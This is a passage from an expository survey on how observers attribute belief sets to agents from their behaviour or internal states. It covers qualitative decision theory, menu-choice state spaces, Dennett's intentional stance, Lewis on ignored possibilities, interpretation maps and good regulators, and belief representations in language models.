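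This works only if the new belief set depends in some regular way on the old one. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose a condition that they call admissibility: the agent keeps every world in its belief set that its new information leaves open, and adds none. If the agent passes from local state $l$ to $l'$, then

$$B(l') = N(B(l)) \cap PW(l') \quad \text{whenever this set is not empty,}$$

where $N$ moves each world forward by the action that the agent has just taken. If the set is empty, the agent's information has ruled out everything it took into account. Its new belief set can then be any non-empty part of $PW(l')$.

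Suppose the robot's can might also be in a cupboard, D. The robot starts with the belief set {A, B} and finds that both places are empty. Its information leaves C and D, so its new belief set may be {C}, {D} or {C, D}. We can describe any such pattern by ranking the places in advance. If A and B have rank 0, C has rank 1 and D has rank 2, the robot will consider C next, and D only if C is empty too.

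Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this is always possible if the agent has perfect recall. Beliefs are admissible exactly when the initial states can be ranked so that the belief set always contains the lowest-ranked states that are still possible. The ranking therefore determines what the agent will believe after any surprise. But the observer can infer only the part of the ranking that has affected the agent's behaviour so far. The robot's path towards A and B doesn't show whether it ranks C above D, so the observer cannot predict where it will go if A and B are both empty.

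One reason for an observer to expect beliefs to change in this way is that it keeps plans stable. Suppose the robot starts with {A, B} and switches to {B, C} halfway there, having seen nothing new. It will turn right, although it had no reason to abandon the plan that looked best at the start. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this cannot happen if beliefs are admissible and the agent obeys a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one act to another when its belief set is $B$, and also when it is $B'$, prefers that act when its belief set is their union.

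They also show that the assumption barely limits which behaviour an observer can explain. If some belief set explains the agent's behaviour at the start, and some set explains it after each surprise, then an admissible belief assignment explains it throughout. This is useful for prediction, but it weakens any claim to have discovered how the agent thinks. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that an observer can treat some agents as having admissible beliefs even when their beliefs actually change in another way. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent itself keeps a ranking of states.

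Several belief sets may fit the same action. The table gives illustrative utilities for a person who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and chooses the option with the best worst case.

| Act | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Carrying the umbrella is best for every belief set except {dry}, so six of the seven sets fit that choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz recommend what they call the most general belief assignment, which makes the fewest assumptions about what the agent has ruled out. Here it contains all three states. If an agent judges acts by their worst cases, an act that is best for each of two sets is also best for their union, so whenever any set fits, there is a largest one that fits.

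Their algorithm for finding the most general assignment starts with the states that the agent's initial information leaves open and reduces them to the largest set that makes its behaviour at that point best. It then goes through the later local states, keeping the part of the set that each one leaves open. If the agent's behaviour at one of them doesn't fit, the algorithm removes the states responsible and starts again. The amount of computation grows at most with the square of the number of initial states and in proportion to the number of local states, so the search is manageable if the observer can do it for a single local state.

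The largest set is a cautious choice for the observer, but it may not be the right one, because a person who is certain of a downpour also carries an umbrella. Adding another option could distinguish the two cases. Suppose the person could instead wear a heavy raincoat, with a utility of 7 in a downpour and 3 otherwise. If she is certain of a downpour, she will take the raincoat, but if she takes all three states into account, she will keep the umbrella, because the raincoat's worst case is 3.

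### Which choices fit the model

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, prove a similar theorem for agents that choose the action with the best worst case. It applies to an agent's full policy, which specifies what the agent would do for every set of states its information might leave open.

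In one of their examples, the weather may be cold, mild or hot. A person wears a sweater if it is certainly cold or if it may be cold or mild, but not in the other five cases. The following utilities are one way to reproduce all seven choices.

| Act | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear a sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Go without | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For instance, if it may be cold or mild, the worst case is 2 with the sweater and 1 without it, so the person wears the sweater. If it may be cold or hot, the worst case is 0 with the sweater and 1 without it, so the person goes without.

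If the agent chooses between two acts and is never indifferent, such utilities exist exactly when the policy is closed under unions. This means that if the agent chooses the same act for two sets of states that its information might leave open, it must also choose that act when its information leaves open the two sets combined. The sweater policy meets this condition. The person goes without a sweater if the weather is certainly mild and if it may be cold or hot, and also does so if it may be any of the three.

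Some sensible policies violate closure under unions. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar if it is Swiss or American, and also if it is Swiss or French. Closure requires him to eat it if it could be any of the three. But suppose Alex goes by averages and treats the possibilities as equally likely, and that eating the bar is worth 3 to him if it is Swiss, −2 if it is not, and 0 if he leaves it alone. The average value of eating it is 0.5 with two possibilities, so he eats it, but −1/3 with three, so he doesn't. An agent that goes by worst cases could not make these three choices under any assignment of utilities, so an observer who saw them all could rule out that decision rule.

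With more than two acts, the policy must rank all the acts for each set of states, and the comparisons implied by these rankings must be consistent. Suppose someone prefers skiing to walking in snow, prefers walking to skiing in rain, and chooses walking when it may either snow or rain. If they go by worst cases, skiing in rain must be worse for them than walking in snow. Suppose similar choices show that jogging in warm weather is worse for them than skiing in rain. Then jogging in warm weather must also be worse than walking in snow. So if they prefer walking to jogging when it is warm, they must also prefer it when it may be either warm or snowing. By the theorem, the utilities exist exactly when the policy is closed under unions and all such chains of comparisons are consistent.

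Here the observer can attribute any utilities to the agent, and the agent takes into account every state its information leaves open. Brafman and Tennenholtz report that with this freedom, letting the agent ignore implausible states adds no new patterns of behaviour. A cook who breaks an egg into the bowl may be ignoring the possibility that it is rotten, or may not mind losing five eggs. So choices can reveal that an agent ignores a state only if the observer learns about the agent's utilities in some other way.

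Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, therefore consider an agent with known utilities and show how its preferences can reveal, for a pair of states, which one it ignores. Suppose the cook's information leaves both states open, and the cook judges each option by its worst outcome but still prefers the bowl to the saucer. If the egg is rotten, the bowl gives a utility of 0, which is lower than any outcome of using the saucer. The bowl is better only if the egg is good, by 10 to 9. A cook who took both states into account would therefore prefer the saucer, so this cook must be treating "rotten" as less plausible than "good" and ignoring it. By the same reasoning, a cook who prefers to throw the egg away is ignoring the good state.

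They then give two conditions under which these comparisons form a consistent account of what the agent believes, assuming that no two utilities are equal. First, the comparisons must not form a cycle, with A more plausible than B, B more plausible than C, and C more plausible than A. Second, choices from larger sets must agree with choices from pairs. If the agent prefers one act to another, the observer finds the state, among the most plausible ones, in which the rejected act does worst. The agent must have the same preference when its information leaves open only that state and any one of the other most plausible states. Some ordering of states by plausibility explains the whole policy if and only if both conditions hold.

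These theorems require more knowledge of an agent's choices than the robot example suggests. With ten states, the agent's information could leave open any of 1,023 non-empty sets, and a policy must cover all of them. The policy also includes the agent's second and third choices, which nobody sees unless the first becomes unavailable. Stalnaker's account requires just as much, since a disposition includes what someone would do in situations that never arise. An observer can get some of this evidence by experiment, as with the raincoat, but must usually rely on a small sample of the agent's choices.

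### Deriving states from choices among menus

So far the observer has supplied the list of states, and the agent's choices have shown only which of them it takes into account. In 1979 the economist David Kreps found a way to derive the list itself from choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with the example of a person who must decide now which menu to choose from at a dinner several months away.

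If an agent knows what she will want, a menu is worth as much to her as its best dish. For example, if she knows she will want steak, the menu {steak, fish} is worth no more to her than {steak}. But if she strictly prefers {steak, fish} to both {steak} and {fish}, she behaves as if there were at least two future states, one in which she will want steak and one in which she will want fish. The observer did not have to put these states into the model beforehand.

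Kreps showed that if a person's preferences among menus satisfy a few mild conditions, she acts as if she were using the formula

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s),$$

where $x$ is a menu, $b$ is a dish on it, and $U(b, s)$ is how much she will want that dish in state $s$. In each state she picks the best dish on the menu, and the value of the menu is the sum of these maximum utilities. One condition is that a longer menu is never worse. Another is that if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference when the menu also includes other dishes.

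However, many different lists of states can explain the same choices. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a person always prefers a menu with more dishes and doesn't care which dishes they are. The table, with dish names I added, shows two sets of future tastes that both fit these preferences.

| Dish | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
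| Fish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the first three states, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the other three, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both lists of states therefore rank longer menus higher, although they share no future taste. Each state in the first list has one favourite dish and a tie between the other two, while no state in the second has a tie.

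Dekel and colleagues remove this ambiguity by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose one menu offers steak or a coin toss between fish and pasta, and a second menu adds a coin toss between steak and fish. With the first list of states, both menus are worth 5, because the added coin toss is never better than both of the other options. With the second list, the shorter menu is worth 4.5 and the longer one 5, because the person would choose the added coin toss in state $t_2$. An observer can therefore tell which list is right by asking whether she prefers the longer menu.

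Their uniqueness theorem generalises this. It assumes that the person can rank all menus consistently, that very small changes to a menu do not make its ranking jump, and that she is not indifferent between all menus. It also assumes indifference to randomisation, meaning that a menu is worth the same to her if she may also toss coins or roll dice to choose from it. Under these conditions, she acts as if she had a set of possible future tastes, and under each taste a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. If the set is finite, it is the only such set that fits her choices, once the observer leaves out tastes that never affect them. If it is infinite, her choices determine it except for tastes at its boundary.

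The proof is geometrical. We can picture lotteries over three dishes as points in a triangle. If a taste ranks lotteries by average utility, lotteries of equal value lie on a straight line. We can therefore draw a menu as a region with straight sides, one for each taste that might be in the set. Moving one side outwards adds lotteries that are better than anything on the old menu by that side's taste, but not by any other. That taste is in the person's set exactly when some addition of this kind matters to her.

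The theorem allows a person to prefer a shorter menu. Someone who expects to be tempted may prefer {salad} to {salad, cake}. The future state in which she would choose the cake then counts against the longer menu. Dekel and colleagues also compare different people's sets of future tastes. If every addition to a menu that matters to one person also matters to another, the second person's set contains the first person's.

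However, the theorem's unique answer may be wrong if the assumption about average utility fails. Dekel and colleagues point out that a person may be sure of her future taste even though that taste does not value lotteries at their average utility. In some such cases, her choices among menus still satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the observer will attribute several possible future tastes to her when she has only one in mind.

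Each state is a possible ranking of the items on the menu, so the states also differ in kind from the places where a can might be. The person may expect to want fish because the evening may be hot, her doctor may advise against red meat, or her mood may change. If two of these conditions would give her the same ranking, they count as one state. A condition that would not affect her ranking, such as a change of government, doesn't appear.

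Her choices do not reveal how likely she thinks each state is, either. If an observer doubles the probability of the fish state and halves all the utilities in it, the value of every menu stays the same. Dekel and colleagues suggest that an observer might be able to identify the probabilities if some of the agent's tastes, such as her attitude to money, were the same in every state, but they leave open which patterns of choice would justify that assumption.

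Dekel and colleagues developed the model for people who know that they cannot list everything that might happen. Such a person may still have a view about how satisfied she might be with each dish, even if she cannot say what her satisfaction would depend on. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether she really foresees these possible tastes or only behaves as if she did. An observer would need to know which conditions in the world go with which of her tastes to conclude that she thinks the evening may be hot, and the observer cannot learn this from her choices among menus.

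## The view that the observer's interpretation supplies the set

People who play against a chess computer can often predict its next move without knowing how its program works. They assume that it wants to win, takes account of where the pieces are, and will choose a good move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. An observer could also predict the machine's behaviour from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what the machine is for (the design stance).

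Jago's *Belief and Bounded Rationality* quotes Dennett's instructions for attributing beliefs to a system. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose", and which desires. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy works well on it. Whether it works is objective, but only someone who adopts the strategy can see what the system believes. Dennett's observer has to supply the system's goal as well as its beliefs, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer already knows the robot's goal and decision rule and looks only for the belief set.

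In the essay "Beyond Belief" (1982), Dennett used the same approach to describe the worlds that an agent has in mind. Suppose a laboratory receives an unfamiliar organism and nobody knows where it came from. Scientists could study its construction and reactions to work out what kind of environment it is equipped for. Dennett called this environment the organism's notional world. It can contain things that harm the organism, as a hedgehog's notional world contains foxes. It can also differ from the real world, since an organism may be equipped for dangers that no longer exist. Many environments that differ only in ways that don't matter to the organism would suit it equally well, so the scientists end up with a set of worlds.

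Observers can match the same internal state with different possible worlds. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Its owners then move it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight puts it into the same state. An observer in the United States would take the state to mean that a quarter has arrived, while an observer in Panama would take it to mean that the local coin has. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but people now use it for a different job.

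### Possibilities that a speaker may ignore

The philosopher David Lewis gave the observer a more limited role in his account of knowledge. *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) starts from something very close to the information set. A person's evidence leaves open every possibility in which the person's experience and memory are exactly as they actually are. If knowing something required it to be true in all of these possibilities, people would know almost nothing, because they might always be hallucinating. The robot on the track had the same problem when the observer included every possible sensor fault.

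Lewis's solution depends on how people use the word "every". Someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty is not talking about all the glasses in the world. Similarly, a person knows a proposition if the evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except for those that "we are properly ignoring". Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, restate the definition so that it refers explicitly to the context $c$ in which someone attributes the knowledge. In the notation used above, the proposition must hold throughout

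$$PW(l) \setminus I(c),$$

where $I(c)$ contains the possibilities that the speakers in that context properly ignore.

Suppose Lewis looks round his study and doesn't see his cat, Possum. His evidence rules out that Possum is lying in plain view on the desk, but not that Possum is shut in a drawer. In many conversations, people could ignore the drawer and truly say that Lewis knows the cat isn't in the study. Once someone mentions the drawer, they are no longer ignoring it, and the same statement is false until somebody looks inside.

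The speakers' context matters here, not the subject's. In another of Lewis's examples, detectives need to find out whether a suspect already knew, when he bought a gun, that he was open to blackmail. They ignore far-fetched possibilities and conclude that he did. The suspect is a sceptical philosopher who ignores very few possibilities. Lewis thinks the detectives may well be right, even though the suspect would have known almost nothing if his own habits of doubt settled the matter.

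However, speakers may not ignore the possibility that is actually true, or one that closely resembles it in an obvious way. If the robot's sensor really has stuck, or if other sensors from the same batch keep sticking, an engineer who ignores this fault cannot truly say that the robot knows its position. Speakers may usually assume that perception and memory are working, and may ignore what everyone around them ignores. They may ignore less when an error would be disastrous, but even a jury may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless, for example, the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

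This is a good account of how engineers decide which faults to leave out when they say what a machine knows. It is less useful for finding a belief set. One of Lewis's rules forbids speakers to ignore a possibility that the subject believes to be true, so they need to know something about the subject's beliefs to apply it. And if the detectives want to predict what the suspect will do next, they need to know which possibilities he himself takes into account, including any they consider far-fetched.

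### Interpretation maps

Dennett's instructions don't specify exactly when a set of attributed beliefs makes sense. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) contains a mathematical test for beliefs with probabilities. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to sets of possible states. The observer assigns a belief set to each internal state of a system and checks whether the sets change the way a careful reasoner's beliefs would.

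Suppose a system in internal state $x$ performs the action $r(x)$, receives a sensor reading $s$, and moves to the internal state $u(x, s)$. The observer adds a model of an environment, which consists of a set of states $Z$ and a rule $f$. For each environment state $z$ and action $a$, the rule gives the next environment state and the reading the system receives. The interpretation map $\psi$ assigns a subset of $Z$ to each internal state. The observer treats the system as certain of the environment's state if $\psi(x)$ has only one member, and as having no idea of it if $\psi(x)$ is the whole of $Z$.

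Now imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set $B$. The person takes action $a$ and receives reading $s$. The states that are still possible are

$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\, z' \in Z : f(z, a) = (z', s) \text{ for some } z \in B \,\}.$$

In other words, the person moves each state in $B$ forward by one step and discards those that would have produced a different reading. An interpretation map is consistent if, for every internal state $x$ and every reading $s$,

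$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x, s)).$$

The new belief set must therefore contain every state that the reasoning leaves open. It may also contain others, because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget information. If no state in $\psi(x)$ could have produced the reading, the reasoning leaves no states open, so the new belief set can be anything.

This resembles Brafman and Tennenholtz's admissibility condition, except that theirs doesn't allow forgetting. A larger difference is that Virgo and colleagues don't require the observer's model to match the real environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz's belief sets are always part of the information set, whereas an interpretation map can give a system beliefs about a world it has never been in, as Dennett's notional worlds do.

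### A device that counts ticks

A small example shows how much the consistency test rules out. A hidden object moves around a ring of four positions, numbered 0 to 3, one step per clock tick. A beep sounds whenever it arrives at 0. A device detects the beeps and counts the ticks since the last one, so each beep sets its count to 0. The device starts in a "no beep yet" state and returns to it if the count is 3 and there is no beep at the next tick. The table gives three ways to interpret the device.

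| Device's state | Exact reading, ring of four | "Anywhere" reading, ring of four | Ring of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beep yet | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | all eight positions |
| Count 0 | {0} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 4} |
| Count 1 | {1} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {1, 5} |
| Count 2 | {2} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {2, 6} |
| Count 3 | {3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {3, 7} |

On the exact reading, a device with count $k$ believes that the position is $k$. If the count is 1 and the next tick is silent, a reasoner would move from {1} to {2}, and the device moves to count 2. If the count is 3 and a beep sounds, the reasoner would move from {3} to {0}, and the device returns to count 0. The model rules out a beep at count 1, so that case places no restriction on the map. Before the first beep, any position is possible, and the beep correctly reduces the set to {0}.

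The state "no beep yet" shows why the test has to allow forgetting. A perfect reasoner who starts with all four positions would have {1, 2, 3} after one silent tick, {2, 3} after two and {3} after three. The device stays in the same state throughout, so the observer must keep assigning it the same set. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, because it contains every position the reasoner would still consider possible. If the test required the sets to match exactly, only the empty set would fit this state.

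The "anywhere" reading is consistent too, since no update can produce a position outside the full set. On this reading the device learns nothing from the beeps and believes nothing about the position.

The last reading uses a different environment, a ring of eight positions with beeps on arrival at 0 and 4. Before the first beep, all eight positions are possible, and the beep leaves {0, 4}. After that, a device with count $k$ believes that the position is $k$ or $k + 4$. A silent tick leads from {1, 5} to {2, 6}, and a tick with a beep leads from {3, 7} to {0, 4}. This reading passes every check that the exact reading passes.

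The two rings don't conflict much, because merging opposite positions turns the larger into the smaller, just as Savage formed a small world by neglecting distinctions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues use such mergers to construct interpretations in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). If one system is a simplified version of another, each of its states stands for the set of original states merged into it, so position 1 on the small ring stands for {1, 5} on the large one. But the number of positions an observer says the device takes into account still depends on which ring the observer uses, and nothing about the device favours either.

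Some readings fail because they are inconsistent. Suppose an observer takes each count to mean the next position, so that count 0 means {1}, count 1 means {2} and count 2 means {3}. If a beep follows count 2, a reasoner would move from {3} to {0}, but the device moves to count 0, which this observer takes to mean {1}.

The test requires the device's beliefs to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. If an engineer moves the beeper so that it sounds on arrival at 2, the device will work exactly as before. On the exact reading, it will now believe that the position is 0 when it is really 2, and every later belief will also be wrong, although its beliefs will still change in the right way.

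### Good regulators and trivial models

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that anything that regulates a system well is a model of it. A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps conditions within acceptable limits. Virgo and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and that researchers have built many robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. They prove a result without the restriction on complexity by asking how an observer can interpret a regulator.

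Let $G$ be the set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. A system is a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of combinations with three properties: it is not empty, it lies entirely within $G$, and a system that starts in $R$ always stays in $R$. Virgo and colleagues then define two maps,

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}, \qquad \phi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in G \,\}.$$

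Here $\psi(x)$ is the belief set that the observer assigns to internal state $x$, and $\phi(x)$ contains the environment states that would satisfy the system's goal. Staying in $R$ means that whenever the environment's state is in the current belief set, its next state will be in the next belief set, which is the consistency condition. Because $R$ lies within $G$, every belief set lies within the corresponding goal set, so the system always believes that its goal is satisfied. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, with beliefs that change consistently. Conversely, any system that an observer can interpret this way, with the real environment as its model, is a good regulator.

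Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per tick when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees or above and on at 20 or below. If it starts within its normal cycle, the temperature is always between 20 and 23 when the heater is on and between 21 and 24 when it is off. The observer can take these ranges as the thermostat's two belief sets. But the thermostat would also succeed from some starting points outside the cycle. If the observer uses the largest possible $R$, the belief sets become 19 to 24 and 20 to 25. Nothing about the thermostat determines which pair is its real beliefs.

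The theorem also applies to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the observer can assign it only one belief set. Under this interpretation, however complicated the environment is, the doorstop always believes that the environment is somewhere in $R$ and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who talks to witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's belief set changes with each clue, and what the detective does next depends on that set. Many robots and animals are somewhere in between, because they keep track of some things and rely on their surroundings for the rest.

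Attributing a goal can rule out a trivial reading. Suppose the counting device opens a hatch whenever its count is 3, and its goal is to keep the hatch closed unless the position is 3. The exact reading fits this goal, because the belief set at count 3 is {3}. The "anywhere" reading does not, because it would have the device open the hatch while believing the position might be 0, 1 or 2. But the observer supplied the goal, and another observer who thinks the hatch may open at any time can keep the "anywhere" reading.

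### How many interpretations a system has

An observer who may choose both the goal and the beliefs can always find some that fit a system's behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and a kind of event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The mathematical details are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

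Every system has at least one permissible attribution, and usually many. An observer can always describe a system as bound to succeed whatever it does, which makes any behaviour optimal, but this description is of little use because it fits every system equally well. McGregor and colleagues prove that a description can single out a system's behaviour as the only optimal one if and only if the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the system always does the same thing after the same history. For such a system, the observer can describe an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible.

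A system that behaves randomly still has permissible attributions, but none under which only its behaviour is optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which would be optimal too. Every system acts optimally for some goal, so an observer can't identify agents by looking for systems that do.

Even when behaviour is clearly purposeful, the observer may have to choose between very different beliefs to attribute to the agent. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that wants to succeed at least once. At the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which has happened. In X, it needs action A to succeed again, while in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. The best policy is always to choose B, because A could only bring a second success, which the agent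 doesn't need.

An observer who sees the agent choose B might say that the agent believes it is in Y. This is permissible, and McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, by assuming at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. But the observer could instead say that the agent thinks it is probably in X and sees no value in a second success. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but the first leaves X, the more likely environment, out of the agent's belief set, while the second includes both environments.

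### Does this make belief arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer must make several choices to call something an agent. The observer must decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, whether its actions originate within it, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The paper calls these choices together a reference frame and describes the choice of frame as arbitrary. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to future work.

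The boundary affects which worlds an agent can rule out. Suppose a shopper has forgotten that the list in her pocket says "milk". If the observer counts the list as part of her memory, her local state rules out every world in which the list omits milk. If the observer counts it as part of her surroundings, those worlds stay open until she looks at the list.

Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system, so their view does not imply that all frames are equally good. For example, an observer of the counting device is free to choose the ring of four, but then cannot assign {1} to count 0 because of how the device responds to a beep. Anyone can confirm this by testing the device.

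Virgo and colleagues take this reply from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett imagines a picture in black and white dots that shows a row of bars, partly hidden by random specks. Someone could send the picture by listing every dot, or by describing the bars and listing the specks as exceptions. If describing the bars makes the message shorter, the pattern is really there, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Similarly, an observer who attributes beliefs to a shopper can predict her route without describing every muscle movement. But Dennett allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same dots, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

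The observer therefore needs a stricter test than consistency. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) test whether a system's internal workings are consistent with the beliefs and goals that an observer attributes to it. They point out that Dennett instead tests whether attributing them improves the observer's predictions. The shopper easily passes Dennett's test. The doorstop passes only the consistency test, because we can predict that it will stay where it is without attributing beliefs to it.

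Millhouse (2021) suggests another way to rank interpretations, on which a system really has a pattern if a short computer program can translate the system's states into that pattern. A program that turns count $k$ into position $k$ is very short. One that matched the vibrations of a rock to the moves of a chess game would probably need a long list of arbitrary pairings. But a program that translates every count into "anywhere" is shorter still, so the observer has to judge interpretations by how informative they are about the world as well as by their simplicity.

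Another possibility is that a system's purpose picks out one interpretation. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open whether a designer's intentions or the system's evolutionary history could do this. The designer's intentions might settle whether the counting device is about a ring of four or a ring of eight, since the designer presumably knew which it was. However, *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) explains that Dennett thinks people understand design, including nature's, by taking the intentional stance. The purposes of evolution are therefore always somewhat open to interpretation, as are the minds it has produced. The coin detector has the same problem after its move to Panama, because its new owners want it for different coins than its designer did.

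These replies show that an observer can't attribute just any beliefs to a system. A useful interpretation has to fit the system's behaviour and help the observer predict it, and most possible interpretations do neither. But several may do both, and they may differ over which worlds the agent takes into account. In such cases, someone who accepts Dennett's view will say there is nothing more to find out. Anyone who disagrees will want evidence from inside the system.

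### Starting from a perfect reasoner

Jago accepts much of Dennett's view but thinks Dennett's method attributes too many beliefs. Dennett's observer begins by assuming that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and then "revises downwards as circumstances dictate". Without the revision, the observer would expect any student who wants to give true answers to do very well in a first-year logic exam, and would conclude that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic believes all its theorems. This is logical omniscience again, and Fagin and colleagues' defence of it doesn't help an observer who wants to predict exam results.

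It is hard to say how far to revise, and in which direction. Jago considers a proposal, based on the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work, that measures an agent's competence by how many layers of "every" and "some" it can handle in a sentence. Agents would then make mistakes about complicated sentences, but they would still believe every logical truth that contains neither word, however long. They would also be equally competent on every subject, whereas a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow much harder arguments about it than about anything else. Jago also considers removing the beliefs that need the longest chains of reasons, but finds that this also fails to allow for specialists' greater competence in their own subjects.

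Jago would instead have the observer build up the agent's beliefs, starting with what the agent says and does. The observer then adds plain facts that the agent has perceived, and conclusions that the agent could reach from there in a limited number of steps. Suppose a woman thinks that black clouds mean rain and that umbrellas keep people dry, and she sees black clouds overhead. A few steps of reasoning explain why she takes an umbrella, so the observer doesn't have to credit her with difficult logic. To allow for specialists, Jago counts only steps that are relevant to the behaviour being explained.

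Under this method, a set of worlds can no longer describe what an agent believes. If the observer stops after a certain number of steps, the woman may believe that there are black clouds and that black clouds mean rain, but not yet that it will rain. No set of possible worlds can represent this, because if the first two propositions are true in every world in the set, so is the third. The forgetting that Virgo and colleagues allow doesn't help, since it only adds worlds to the set, and whatever follows from the remaining beliefs is still true in every world. This limitation matters for a student in an exam, though it hardly matters for the counting device.

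Jago's observer still has to choose how many steps to allow, and will choose whatever number explains the behaviour of interest. The observer also has to choose the rules of reasoning the agent follows. For people, Jago suggests rules typical of human reasoning. For an artificial system, he recommends the rules the system actually uses, and an observer has to look inside the system to find them.

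## The view that the agent's internal states encode the set

Suppose two robots set off along the left-hand side to look for the can. The first has a list of the places A, B and C. It has marked C as empty and works out its route from the other two. The second follows a fixed series of steering commands that happens to produce the same route. An observer who relies on their choices would attribute the belief set {A, B} to both. A representationalist would attribute it only to the first, because only the first contains something that stands for the three places and uses it to choose where to go.

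An engineer could check this by removing the mark from C. The first robot would then plan a different route. The second has no entry for C. The engineer could rewrite its commands, but no single change would make it take C into account. Starting both robots from a different place might also distinguish them, unless the second had enough memory to hold a suitable series of commands for every starting place. Even then, a representationalist would say the two differ in what they believe.

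Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason for looking inside language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. To find out which of two things a person thinks more likely, we can ask them to pick one and offer them a dollar if the one they pick is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read every number inside the model, change some of them and run it again. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts of belief, an agent can have beliefs without internal representations.

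The first robot's belief set is easy to read because someone labelled its list. Nobody writes a labelled list for a trained neural network, so researchers need another way to decide which distinctions to look for.

### Deriving the states from the data

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, offers one. The method is to compare the sequences that someone might have observed so far. If two pasts give the same probability to every possible future, a predictor can treat them as one. In simplified notation, the definition in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) is

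$$x \sim x' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid x').$$

Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no smaller set of states predicts as well, and that no other set of the same size does either.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that repeatedly sends 0, then 1, then a random bit R. A listener who tunes in partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next. If the listener first hears a 1, it may be the fixed 1, in which case R is next, or the random bit, in which case 0 is next. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. This reasoning continues in the table.

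| Bits heard so far | What comes next | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 or R (1/3 each) | 1/2 |
| 1 | R (2/3) or 0 (1/3) | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 (2/3) or 0 (1/3) | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 or 1 (1/2 each) | 1/2 |
| 11, 010 or 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 00, 100 or 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 01, 001 or 101 | R | 1/2 |

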